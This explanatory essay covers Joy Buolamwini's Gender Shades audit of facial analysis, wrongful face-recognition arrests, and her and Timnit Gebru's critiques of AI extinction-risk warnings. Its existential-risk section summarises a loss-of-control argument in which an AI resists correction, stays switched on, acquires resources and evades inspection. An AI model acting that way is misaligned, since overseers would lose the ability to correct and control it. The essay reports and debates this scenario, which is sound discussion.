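# Joy Buolamwini on present AI harms and existential risk

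## Buolamwini's research and the 2023 dispute over extinction risk

Joy Buolamwini is a Canadian-American computer scientist who studies algorithmic bias, meaning systematic differences in how well or how fairly automated systems treat different groups of people. She did her best-known research as a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab. *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), given to a committee of the US House of Representatives, recounts how facial analysis software failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask. In 2016 she founded the Algorithmic Justice League, a non-profit organisation that uses research, art and campaigning to expose harm from AI systems. Her book *Unmasking AI* came out in October 2023, after prominent researchers and executives had warned earlier that year that AI might one day wipe out humanity. Drawing on several years of measuring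 how commercial software fails, Buolamwini objects that such warnings divert money and lawmakers' attention from people whom AI is hurting now.

### The Gender Shades audit

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested whether commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph work equally well for everyone. The study was an algorithmic audit, an outside test of a deployed system that measures its errors for different groups. Gebru, a computer scientist then at Microsoft Research, later became a leading critic of warnings about AI extinction risk.

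They began with the photographs that researchers usually used to test facial analysis. People with lighter skin made up 79.6% of the subjects in IJB-A, a US government collection, and 86.2% in Adience, another collection. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4% of IJB-A, so a program could get half of them wrong and lose just over two percentage points of overall accuracy.

Buolamwini and Gebru assembled a new collection of official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. Women hold a large share of the seats in these parliaments, and the populations of the three African and three Nordic countries are near opposite ends of the range of human skin colour. The portraits were easy to get because governments post them online under permissive licences.

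The researchers then labeled each portrait by skin type and gender. For skin type, they used the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-type classification from dermatology. Three annotators, including Buolamwini and Gebru, proposed a type for each face, and a dermatologist gave the definitive one. Because judgments from photographs might be off by one type, Buolamwini and Gebru merged types I to III into "lighter" and types IV to VI into "darker". They labeled gender as "female" or "male" based on name, title and appearance. The tested products offered only those two labels, and the researchers acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people.

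In April and May 2017 they evaluated three products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the percentage of faces each one misclassified.

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

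IBM's product was right on 87.9% of all faces, compared with about 50% for random guessing. Its accuracy was 99.7% for lighter-skinned men and 65.3% for darker-skinned women, a gap of 34.4 percentage points.

The overall figure conceals this because it is a weighted average, with each group counting in proportion to its share of the photographs. Darker-skinned women were 21.3% of the collection, darker-skinned men 25.0%, lighter-skinned women 23.3% and lighter-skinned men 30.3%:

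0.213 × 65.3 + 0.250 × 88.0 + 0.233 × 92.9 + 0.303 × 99.7 ≈ 87.8

Rounding accounts for the missing tenth of a point. Now keep IBM's accuracy for each group exactly as it is and swap in the mix of people found in IJB-A, where 59.4% are lighter-skinned men:

0.044 × 65.3 + 0.160 × 88.0 + 0.202 × 92.9 + 0.594 × 99.7 ≈ 94.9

Overall accuracy rises by seven points, although the product has not improved for anyone. A vendor who tested only on a collection like that could report about 95% in good faith and never learn that the software fails on a third of darker-skinned women. In the balanced collection, darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the faces but accounted for roughly three fifths of IBM's errors.

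Image quality could have contributed to the gap, since the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the South African parliament alone, where image quality was consistent and skin types varied most. They found the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's errors there were on darker-skinned women. The comparison is small, with only 91 lighter-skinned members, but it makes image quality an unlikely explanation for the whole gap. They were more cautious about treating skin colour itself as the cause, noting that darker skin may be associated with facial shapes or styles of gender presentation that were rare in the companies' training data.

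The audit tested three products at a single point in time, and IBM and Microsoft revised theirs after the results came out. It tested how well the products guessed a person's gender, which is a different task from recognising who the person is.

### From an error rate to an arrest

Errors that are harmless in a test, such as misclassifying someone's gender, cause harm when an institution acts on them and they fall more heavily on some people than on others. In her 2019 testimony, Buolamwini called this "error inequity" and gave the example of officials who purge voter rolls with name-matching software that handles some names badly. She also described "exclusion overhead", the extra time and effort people spend trying to fit a system designed around somebody else. One transgender Uber driver reported more than 100 photo identity checks over 18 months. The driver had to pull over and lose working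 time for each check, and Uber eventually suspended the account.

Buolamwini and Gebru warned at the start of *Gender Shades* (2018) that police could wrongly accuse someone after a confident misidentification from security footage. Two years later this happened to Robert Williams, a Black man living near Detroit.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented Williams, describes the case in *Williams v. City of Detroit*. Someone stole watches from a Shinola shop in 2018. Detroit police sent a blurry still from the shop's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned Williams's expired driving-licence photograph as a possible match. Detectives put that photograph in a line-up, which they showed to a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the same poor footage. A detective then applied for a warrant without telling the magistrate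 how weak both steps were. In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours. It was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match.

The software made the first mistake, but it led to an arrest only because several people acted on it. The line-up added no independent evidence, although it appeared to, because the witness knew nothing beyond the image that the software had misidentified.

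Williams sued in April 2021 and settled in June 2024. White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* that Detroit agreed to pay $300,000 and to review cases from 2017 to 2023 in which police had used facial recognition. Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match, or on a line-up that follows directly from one. A court can enforce the terms for four years. The three people known by then to have been arrested this way in Detroit were all Black, according to the ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy*.

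These arrests show that the kind of harm *Gender Shades* predicted is real, but not that the error rates it measured caused them, because Detroit used software for a different task. Earlier research that the paper cites is more relevant, because it found that face recognition systems used by US police were less accurate on women, Black people and young adults. Three known arrests also don't give an error rate, which would require knowing how many searches police ran and how many of those pointed to the wrong person.

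Wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition have continued, and their number had passed a dozen by June 2026, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police had jailed over a bad cheque presented at a bank he had not visited. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

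### Existential risk and the ideas around it

The 2023 warnings were about harm on a much larger scale. Existential risk, or x-risk, is the risk that AI causes human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe, usually through systems that humans cannot control. Many accounts of it involve superintelligence, a hypothetical AI, not necessarily conscious, that is far more capable than humans at nearly every mental task.

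The basic argument about loss of control starts from how developers train advanced systems. They reward results that score well rather than writing out a system's behaviour line by line, so what it ends up pursuing may differ from what they intended. Staying switched on, acquiring money or computing power, and avoiding correction are likely to help it achieve whatever goal it has. Overseers can catch and retrain a weak system that behaves this way, but they might fail with one more capable than they are, and if it gained a decisive advantage they would get no second attempt. The system would not need to be malicious, but developers would have to be able to build it, training would have to leave a dangerous mismatch in its goals, and people would have to give it enough access to act on them.

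Two further ideas explain why some people rank this risk above almost everything else. Effective altruism is a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to decide where money and careers do the most good. If a project lowered the chance of human extinction by one in a million, its expected benefit would be about 8,000 lives, counting only the roughly eight billion people now alive. Longtermism is the view that protecting the very large number of people who may live in the future is a key moral priority. On that view, the expected benefit is enormously larger, because extinction would also prevent all those future lives. The weak point in this calculation is the one-in-a-million figure, which no one can measure the way Buolamwini and Gebru measured an error rate.

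Effective altruism, longtermism and the fear of extinction from AI can be held separately, though critics and admirers often treat them as one. Many effective altruists work on malaria or the treatment of farm animals. Someone who has never heard of longtermism can still fear extinction from AI, because the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough.

### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

Until late 2022 these were specialist concerns. On 30 November, the American company OpenAI launched ChatGPT, a program that answers questions and follows instructions in ordinary conversation, and made it free to use as a "research preview" (OpenAI, 2022). The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT reached 100 million monthly users by the end of January. According to the technology think tank ITIF (2023), TikTok took about nine months to reach that number and Instagram two and a half years. UBS based its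 estimate on web-traffic data from an analytics firm (Hu, 2023), so the exact figure is uncertain, but ChatGPT's user base clearly grew quickly.

The first of 2023's big public warnings was *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter dated 22 March from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology. Signatories called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and on governments to impose a pause if the laboratories would not agree to a public and verifiable one. The letter covered propaganda and the automation of jobs as well as the question "Should we risk loss of control of our civilization?", and its demands included watermarks for synthetic content and legal liability for harm. Its notes cited Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*,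 a standard work on existential risk, and a paper on the dangers of large language models that Gebru had co-written.

More than 1,100 people had signed by 29 March, according to Fortune (2023), and 27,565 by 5 May. The list that the Future of Life Institute published that day includes academic computer scientists such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and businessmen such as Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It also includes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu and several heads of organisations devoted to existential risk.

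On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement with its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). Its single sentence reads: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside ..." It did not request a pause or list any policies. According to the preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept it brief because people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks.

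Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed the statement. This time the heads of the leading laboratories signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who have both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, also signed. Leaders from Meta did not. In the accompanying release, the Center for AI Safety also called it crucial to address the damage AI was already doing, but the sentence people signed does not mention it.

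Governments took up the subject on 1 and 2 November, when the United Kingdom hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. About 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society attended, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Britain announced an AI Safety Institute to test advanced models. Participating governments and companies agreed on state-led testing of new models before release, and the countries present backed a scientific report, led by Bengio, on the risks.

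Twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union also agreed a joint text, the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). It does not contain the word "extinction", but the signatories wrote of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberate or unintentional, from the most capable models, and singled out risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology. Earlier, they listed fairness, privacy and bias mitigation among the issues that needed attention, and called all of them "critically important". The plan of work at the end, however, is for "addressing frontier AI risk", the risk from the most advanced models.

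## Buolamwini's argument and how she has put it since 2023

*Unmasking AI* came out on 31 October 2023, the day before the Bletchley Park summit opened. In chapter 12, Buolamwini (2023) interrupts a story about a dinner to explain her view of existential risk. In February 2018, just after she presented *Gender Shades* at a conference in New York, a corporate sponsor invited her, Gebru and other researchers to a private dinner. The host told the guests that they were in a battle over what AI would become and that "we hold power". Buolamwini replied that they did not all have the same power. An argument followed about who should decide what AI does for people in Africa, and several guests left before dessert.

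The passage on existential risk reflects her views in 2023 more than those at the dinner, since she discusses money that Anthropic raised after its founding in 2021. She makes several claims in the passage that need different kinds of support.

### Effective altruism and longtermism

Buolamwini approaches effective altruism through her own early attempt to do good with technology. As an undergraduate, working from her family's home in Tennessee, she built a survey app for the Carter Center, a charity that was fighting malaria and trachoma, an infection that can cause blindness, in Ethiopia. In the Ethiopian town of Kombolcha, the internet was too slow to upload the surveys, and the tablets had no keyboard for Amharic, which health workers needed. She rewrote the app at night under a mosquito net, and her team made a keyboard. The app eventually worked, and she told the podcast Design Matters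 in 2025 that it cut a job of 30 to 90 days to one. She came away asking why local programmers had not done the work, and wary of people who set priorities for places they barely know.

She came across effective altruism later, around the time she went to Oxford as a Rhodes scholar, and found it "at first enticing". One option its advocates offered students was "earning to give", which meant taking a lucrative job, in investment banking for example, and donating to charities that trusted researchers had judged effective. Her main objection is that this "entrenches the status quo". Donors can relieve suffering without changing company practices or the distribution of power that made charity necessary. She also thinks that ranking causes by the amount of good they do leaves out injustice and favours whatever people can count. Robert Williams's thirty hours in a cell would score far below a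 life saved by a bed net. But the police held him there and could stop doing the same to others, so he has a claim on them that a ranking of donations leaves out.

This objection applies to bed nets as much as to AI, so someone could accept all of it and still fear extinction.

Buolamwini agrees with longtermists that people owe something to their descendants, and points out that many ancient cultures taught people to look after the earth for later generations. She disagrees about what this duty requires, and says that safeguarding future generations "means taking care of present and addressable dangers". She describes longtermists as worrying instead about AI's threat to "hypothetical people who do not yet exist". This description leaves out people who worry about existential risk because it threatens those alive today.

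She then wonders whether the real worry is that "those with power now fear becoming marginalized by advanced technology", with machine overlords replacing human ones, whose decisions, she says, already harm billions of people. She gives no evidence of what anyone privately fears. If she is right, this would help explain why existential risk grips powerful people who have paid less attention to wrongful arrests, but it would not show whether a superintelligent system is possible.

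### What she says about existential risk

Buolamwini says she does not believe AI systems "by themselves pose an existential risk as superintelligent agents". She calls it a "hyperbolic jump" to say we are on the way to sentient systems that will destroy humankind. She does not say which step in the argument about loss of control she thinks fails, and most of the passage is about priorities.

Buolamwini argues that existing AI systems that have demonstrably hurt people are more dangerous than hypothetical "sentient" ones "because they are real". Her examples are software that wrongly labels people as criminal suspects, robots in policing, and self-driving cars that track pedestrians badly. If "dangerous" means doing harm now, she is right, because a system that nobody has built cannot hurt anyone. But people also call something dangerous because of what it might do. In that sense, her claim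 depends on how likely a catastrophe is and how bad it would be, and her case rests on the judgment that the idea is far-fetched. The word "sentient" also makes the opposing view easier to dismiss, since the argument about loss of control does not require a conscious machine.

Her most important claim for the wider dispute is that minimising existing harms by saying hypothetical existential ones are more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She objects to a ranking that plays down present harms, and soon afterwards adds that she is "not opposed to preventing the creation of fatal AI systems". Her criticism would not apply to a researcher who studied loss of control and also took wrongful arrests seriously, although the two kinds of work might still compete for grants.

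The claim holds only if funders and lawmakers act on the ranking, and if at least some of the money or time they spend on extinction would otherwise have gone to addressing existing harms. Her evidence about money is Anthropic, which she describes as an AI safety company that received more than $700 million in less than eighteen months. She asks what similar resources could do for harms that are "neither hypothetical nor distant". The figure shows how much a company could raise while presenting itself as concerned with safety. It is weaker evidence that money was diverted, because Anthropic also builds AI models to sell, and investors who hoped for a return would not necessarily have given the same money to people auditing face recognition.

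Buolamwini explains how lawmakers' attention might shift from present harms to existential risk, but she doesn't identify a bill or hearing that lost out as a result. She cites a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which an AI with the goal of making as many paper clips as possible coerces powerful people into diverting resources to paper clips. She says this may sound trivial, but elite institutions teach such examples to students who will go on to run companies and governments.

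Buolamwini also argues that companies that say they fear extinction could show they mean it by not releasing the tools they say could end humanity. The remark was pointed in 2023, when the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the extinction statement but were still developing more capable models. A company might answer that less careful rivals would go ahead anyway. Releasing the tools could cast doubt on a company's sincerity, but the risk could still be real.

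She also wants stopping to be an option for AI generally, including systems already in use. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked whether she wanted a course reversal on popular generative AI tools, she pointed to Facebook, which deleted a billion faceprints around the time of a $650 million settlement over its use of people's face data. The deletion shows that a large company can withdraw something it has built. It also suggests that a lawsuit may be needed, which is why she puts more faith in legislation than in promises.

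Buolamwini wants governments to ban outright any AI weapon that automates the killing of people. She supports the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which began in 2013 and seeks an international law against such weapons. She explained why to Syed (2023), in *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice*, after seeing a video of a four-legged robot with a gun on its back. If such a robot used face recognition, a false match could lead it to kill a civilian. She thought these weapons would be extremely dangerous even if they worked equally well on everyone.

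None of this requires a machine with goals of its own, because people would build and deploy the weapon. Some of those she criticises have also supported such a ban. More than a thousand AI researchers called for one in a 2015 open letter, along with Elon Musk and Steve Wozniak, who both later signed the pause letter.

Finally, she argues that fixing today's faults is a way to protect the future, by which she means one where the burdens of AI do not fall mainly on people who are already marginalised. Some of the same tools, such as outside testing and the power to halt a project, might help with more capable systems. But a company could remove every racial disparity from its software and still not know how to control a system smarter than its engineers.

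### The excoded and slow violence

Buolamwini's answer to existential risk relies largely on a word she coined, "excoded", for people whom AI systems harm or put at risk. The word plays on "excluded", and her examples in chapter 12 are mostly of people who fail to get something they need. A hospital that uses AI for triage leaves a patient without care, a lender turns down a loan, an employer's software screens out a résumé, or a tenant-screening program keeps someone out of a flat.

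She writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly" through such decisions. To explain how, she borrows the term "structural violence" from the Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung, who used it for the harm institutions do when they keep people from meeting basic needs. People without medical care, housing or work tend to live shorter lives, even though no one fires a weapon. An automated system that helps decide who goes without these things contributes to those deaths.

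In Sixth Street's *A Conversation with Dr. Joy Buolamwini*, recorded at an investors' conference in the summer of 2024, she gave the example of a patient who misses out on a kidney transplant because of a "race-based correction". For years, the formulas that US doctors used to estimate kidney function raised the result for Black patients. Their kidneys appeared healthier than those of other patients with the same blood test result, so they could take longer to qualify for a transplant. The example shows how broadly she uses "AI", since the formula was a short equation with a multiplier, not a system like ChatGPT.

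Buolamwini's examples establish that AI can contribute to early deaths, but not how many. Such deaths are hard to count because one would have to know what a doctor or landlord would have decided without the software, and human gatekeepers discriminate too. Buolamwini grants that people are fallible, but she objects that institutions replace them with flawed machines that people assume to be objective, which makes a bad decision harder to challenge.

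The breadth of the term "excoded" causes a similar difficulty. She told Syed that anyone can be excoded, and her examples in that interview range from Porcha Woodruff, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested when she was eight months pregnant, to the actor Tom Hanks, whose AI-generated double advertised a service he had not endorsed. This breadth helps her argue that everyone has a stake in the subject, but it makes harm to the excoded hard to compare with extinction, because the group includes both people who lost their freedom and people who were embarrassed.

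In the book, Buolamwini writes that when she thinks of x-risk, "I also think of the risk and reality of being excoded". *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, a lightly edited excerpt published by MIT Technology Review, omits "also" and has her thinking of people whom AI is harming now or may harm. She adds a second meaning to "x-risk" in the book, but a reader of the excerpt could think that she had replaced the first. Her later interviews are closer to the excerpt. The missing word changes the tone more than the substance, because she had already rejected the idea of superintelligent agents as an existential risk in the book.

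### Congress and the White House

Buolamwini was raising present harms with lawmakers well before the 2023 warnings. In testimony to the House science committee in 2019, she argued that nobody could easily opt out of AI. A neighbour might install a camera with face recognition, a stranger might post a photograph online, and an employer might screen a job application with software it had not disclosed. She said that people already marginalised by society often fared worse.

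On 20 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Buolamwini put her case to President Joe Biden at a closed meeting in a San Francisco hotel. The White House had invited eight experts, and she describes the meeting in the epilogue of *Unmasking AI*. After one expert talked about AI tutors for every student, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, said it was time to discuss the dangers and called on Buolamwini.

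She gave President Biden a photograph of Robert Williams with his two daughters and told him about Williams's arrest. Biden asked whether it had happened because Williams was African American. She said yes, and cited US government tests in which some face recognition algorithms failed ten to a hundred times more often on Asian and African American faces than on white ones. When he asked what he should do, she said the United States should lead on "biometric rights", meaning people's control over data about their faces and voices. She wanted the Transportation Security Administration to stop using face recognition at airport checkpoints for domestic flights, and the government to stop using it for mass surveillance. The European Parliament had voted the week before to restrict live face recognition in public places, and she warned that America was going the other way.

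Buolamwini had a few minutes with the president at the height of the argument about AI and extinction, and she used them to talk about face recognition, which matches the priorities in her book. Her host gave her the job of introducing the dangers of AI, which is slight evidence that talk of extinction had not shut out people like her.

### Interviews from late 2023 to 2026

When journalists repeatedly asked Buolamwini about extinction while she was promoting her book, she turned to the "excoded", her term for people harmed by AI. In WHYY's highlights from her NPR *Fresh Air* interview, *‘If you have a face, you have a place in the conversation’*, she said that a self-driving car doesn't need to be superintelligent to kill someone it fails to detect. At a December panel included in WIRED's *AI Horizons* (2023), the moderator asked what existential risk she saw. She said she thought "more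 of the excoded", and spoke of armed forces that use AI to choose targets while knowing that civilians will die. She also cited a lawsuit accusing the insurer UnitedHealthcare of cutting off patients' care based on an algorithm that, according to the plaintiffs, was wrong about 90% of the time.

IEEE Spectrum put the question most directly in January 2024, when it asked her opinion of superintelligent AI as an existential risk to our species. She replied that the x-risk that concerned her was "the x-risk of being excoded", then named autonomous weapons and slow deaths from lack of health care, housing and economic opportunity. Her answer shows what she thinks deserves attention, but she did not say how likely she thought the risk from superintelligent AI was. Her reasons for dismissing that risk are in the few sentences in chapter 12.

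In the same months she described growing public attention to the harms she studies. She told the WIRED audience that people used to scoff at the idea of a racist computer, and that now "everyone has to at least say" there is bias. When Syed asked what governments were getting right and wrong, Buolamwini praised the European Union's draft AI law and was encouraged that Biden's new executive order included protection from algorithmic discrimination. She said most discussions left out redress for people AI had already hurt. Her own account of 2023 is therefore partly one of success. That is compatible with her claim about diversion, because attention to bias could have grown and still been less than it would have been without the talk of extinction.

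At the investors' conference in 2024, her interviewer at Sixth Street suggested that she found questions about killer robots unhelpful. She corrected him, saying that worries about armed drones with face recognition were "extremely valid" and mentioning the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. But she set aside the idea of computers growing clever enough to rise up, because people do not need "some hypothetical future" to motivate them to build better systems.

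Buolamwini has added to her list of present harms as the technology has developed. In late 2023 she talked about voice clones, deepfakes and the use of artists' work without permission. At an event with OpenAI's Sam Altman that November, she worried about how synthetic media would affect elections (The Stanford Daily, *OpenAI CEO, Algorithmic Justice League founder call for responsible and equitable AI*, 2023). She also began to warn of an "apprentice gap," in which people may never get the practice that makes them experts if AI takes over entry-level work.

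By 2025, airport face scans had become a main focus of Buolamwini's campaigning. Travellers have the right to refuse them, but the Algorithmic Justice League collected reports from people who had not known this or had been pressured by staff. Buolamwini told Design Matters that the Department of Homeland Security had responded by agreeing to mention the right on its screens. She was also worried about wearable devices that record every conversation, and about a proposal in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Existential risk did not come up in the interview, including when she discussed this threat to legislation.

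Her emphasis within face recognition has also shifted. *Gender Shades* measured errors, and she told her 2024 audience that her early work had concentrated on accuracy figures. She now stresses that a perfectly accurate system could be worse in one respect, because a government could use it to follow everyone. This concern about AI that works brings her slightly nearer to people who fear very capable systems, though in her account humans remain in charge and are the source of the danger.

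Buolamwini spoke in Nairobi in 2025 for *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI*, a podcast from the Institute for Ethics in AI that Oxford University released in February 2026. She described content moderators in Kenya who go through traumatic material for low pay, and data centres that compete with local people for water and electricity. She compared AI to the trade in blood diamonds and spoke of "blood AI". She also returned to face recognition and redress.

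Buolamwini still makes her argument about slow harm alongside these newer subjects. In April 2026 she discussed it again with the futurist Sinead Bovell in *The Hidden Biases Built Into Every AI System* (Bovell, 2026). According to the episode listing, the section "Existential Risk vs. Systemic Harm" runs just over a minute, followed by about four and a half minutes on what Buolamwini means when she says that AI could kill us slowly.

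## Gebru and others who said extinction talk was a distraction

Buolamwini objects that ranking extinction above present harms takes resources from people AI is hurting. Timnit Gebru, who wrote *Gender Shades* with her, has made the same complaint more harshly, adding that talk of extinction helps companies sell AI and escape responsibility for what it does.

Gebru joined Google in 2018 hoping to change it from within, according to Communications of the ACM's *Finding an Alternate Way Forward with AI*. She left in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the costs of large language models and their tendency to reproduce racism. Democracy Now!'s *Deep Unlearning* (2026) says Google fired her, while Google has maintained that she resigned. She then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), a non-profit independent of the big technology companies.

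### The "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter

The disputed paper was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), which Gebru wrote with Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. They use "stochastic parrot" to mean a program that combines words according to how likely they are to occur together, without understanding them. The pause letter of March 2023 cited the paper in its first footnote. The four women published a reply on 31 March.

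They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, including watermarks for synthetic media, which they had recommended themselves. But they wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these proposals, as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* lists the problems they considered more urgent: companies exploiting workers and taking data on a huge scale, synthetic media spreading prejudice and falsehood, and power becoming concentrated in a few hands.

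Their main objection was to the letter's description of AI as "powerful digital minds". People who believe there is a mind behind the text will trust it too easily, and when something goes wrong they may blame the machine instead of its builders. A lawmaker preoccupied with controlling a digital mind might never ask who took the training data or what the workers who labelled it earned. According to the summary that accompanies DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

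The Future of Life Institute answered that it recognised discrimination, concentrated economic power and other existing harms. Mitchell had told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have". "Ignoring" was too strong, since the letter also raised propaganda and legal liability. But its central demand was a pause on systems more powerful than GPT-4, which would have left every existing product on the market.

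Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a computer scientist whose work the letter also cited, objected on different grounds. She had argued that existing AI could make nuclear war or climate change more dangerous, and that it "does not need to reach human-level intelligence" to do so. Someone could therefore worry about existential risk and still think the letter was wrong about where that risk comes from.

### Gebru and Torres on the pursuit of general AI

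Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres next asked why companies were trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined system able to do almost any mental task. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024) traces the goal to seven overlapping movements whose initials form the acronym: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Transhumanists want to use technology to enhance human beings, and several of the other movements look forward to a future in space or to minds running on computers.

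Gebru and Torres argue that these ideas descend from twentieth-century British and American eugenics, whose supporters wanted to improve the human stock and ranked people by supposed fitness. They say that both this ambition and the discriminatory attitudes survived. The summary of DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* adds that people building AGI use the language of "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to evade accountability. For Gebru and Torres, people who warn of extinction and people who promise utopia therefore share a vision in which a superior intelligence decides humanity's future, and disagree mainly about how to get there safely.

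This history may help explain why wealthy donors found AGI attractive, but it doesn't show whether AGI would be dangerous. Someone with no interest in human enhancement can make the argument about loss of control, and the argument's origins, even if they were bad, would not make it false. The "TESCREAL" label also covers people who disagree with one another. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan describes a "loosely connected group of beliefs" and questions whether grouping them under one name explains anything.

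The paper also makes an argument about safety testing that does not depend on its argument about eugenics. Engineers can test a system with a specific purpose because they know what it is supposed to do and under what conditions. Nobody can specify this for a machine meant to do everything, so nobody can properly test it for safety, according to the abstract republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

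Critics of talk about "rogue" AI sometimes compare AI to a bridge. Moskovitz (2026) quotes a WIRED interview in which the speaker says that after a bridge collapses, people ask who built it so badly, not why it "decided" to fall. The comparison is persuasive about blame but less helpful about prevention, because people who fear loss of control think a capable AI system might try to evade inspection, which a bridge can't do. These people could also accept everything Gebru and Torres say about testing, since much of what they fear is a powerful system that nobody can test.

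### Gebru's position in 2026

By November 2026, three years after the pause letter, Gebru had become more openly scornful of the idea of superintelligence. She told Duran (2026), in *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, that she kept having to explain to journalists that "magical machine gods don't exist". She also recalled asking Elon Musk in 2015 why he worried about AI when climate change was the existential risk. Musk replied that climate change would not kill every human, but AI could. He had a point by the usual definition of existential risk. But Gebru was asking about priorities, and the survival of others makes little difference to someone whose home is flooding.

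She said such warnings carried a "coded message" that the technology will bring utopia if the "good guys" control it and an apocalypse if anyone else does. She connected the recent rhetoric with defence contracts and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's planned share sales. In the same answer, she said the companies were now using that rhetoric as an excuse not to sell shares. Both could be true at different times, but her explanation of the companies' motives is hard to test if it applies whether or not they sell shares.

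Her claim about regulation is easier to check. On 29 September, President Trump and technology executives agreed on voluntary safety standards. Two days later, Gebru told Goodman (2026), in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*, that industry leaders were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying to police themselves, so that nobody would hold them liable under existing laws. She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. Voluntary standards fit her description, since a company can break them without a legal penalty. But liability makes companies pay only after the damage is done, so it is of little use against a catastrophe with no survivors.

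Gebru also thinks poor science leads people to overestimate what AI can do. She told Satyanarayana (*Timnit Gebru*, 2026) that her field had become "corporate-driven and sloppy", and that researchers were neglecting basic rules such as not testing a system on the data used to train it. She wanted research money from sources other than corporations or the military. The model she named was Te Hiku Media, a small New Zealand organisation that uses its own computers to build language-revitalisation tools.

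Others also called extinction talk a distraction that autumn. Lennard (2026) wrote in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI* that people offered a choice between apocalypse and redemption are being asked to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich.

### Hanna and Bender, from 2023 to the Sanders panel

Alex Hanna, director of research at DAIR, and Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, made their case to a general audience in Scientific American in August 2023. *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* begins with wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, all from products already on sale. Hanna and Bender accused company labs of using pseudoscientific reports to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

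They also worried about what people would use chatbots to replace. Sellers were offering text generators as a remedy for shortages of teachers, affordable health care and legal aid. Poor people would get a machine that produces plausible text where richer people get a professional. Exaggerating the machine's intelligence makes this substitution easier to defend, even if the exaggeration comes as a warning. This mechanism is more specific than competition for grants, and it would operate even if money for AI safety took nothing from work on bias.

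In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, Bender and Hanna (2026) played and criticised clips from a panel on the existential threat of AI hosted by Bernie Sanders, a left-wing US senator they admired. His guests were Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger and two Chinese experts. Hanna was frustrated that Sanders mentioned data centres and labour only in passing. When Krueger warned about autonomous agents, Hanna said he was moving accountability away from the people who decide to connect such software to critical systems. Krueger said he would be surprised if superintelligence took twenty years. Bender said she would be surprised too, "'cause I think it's never gonna happen!"

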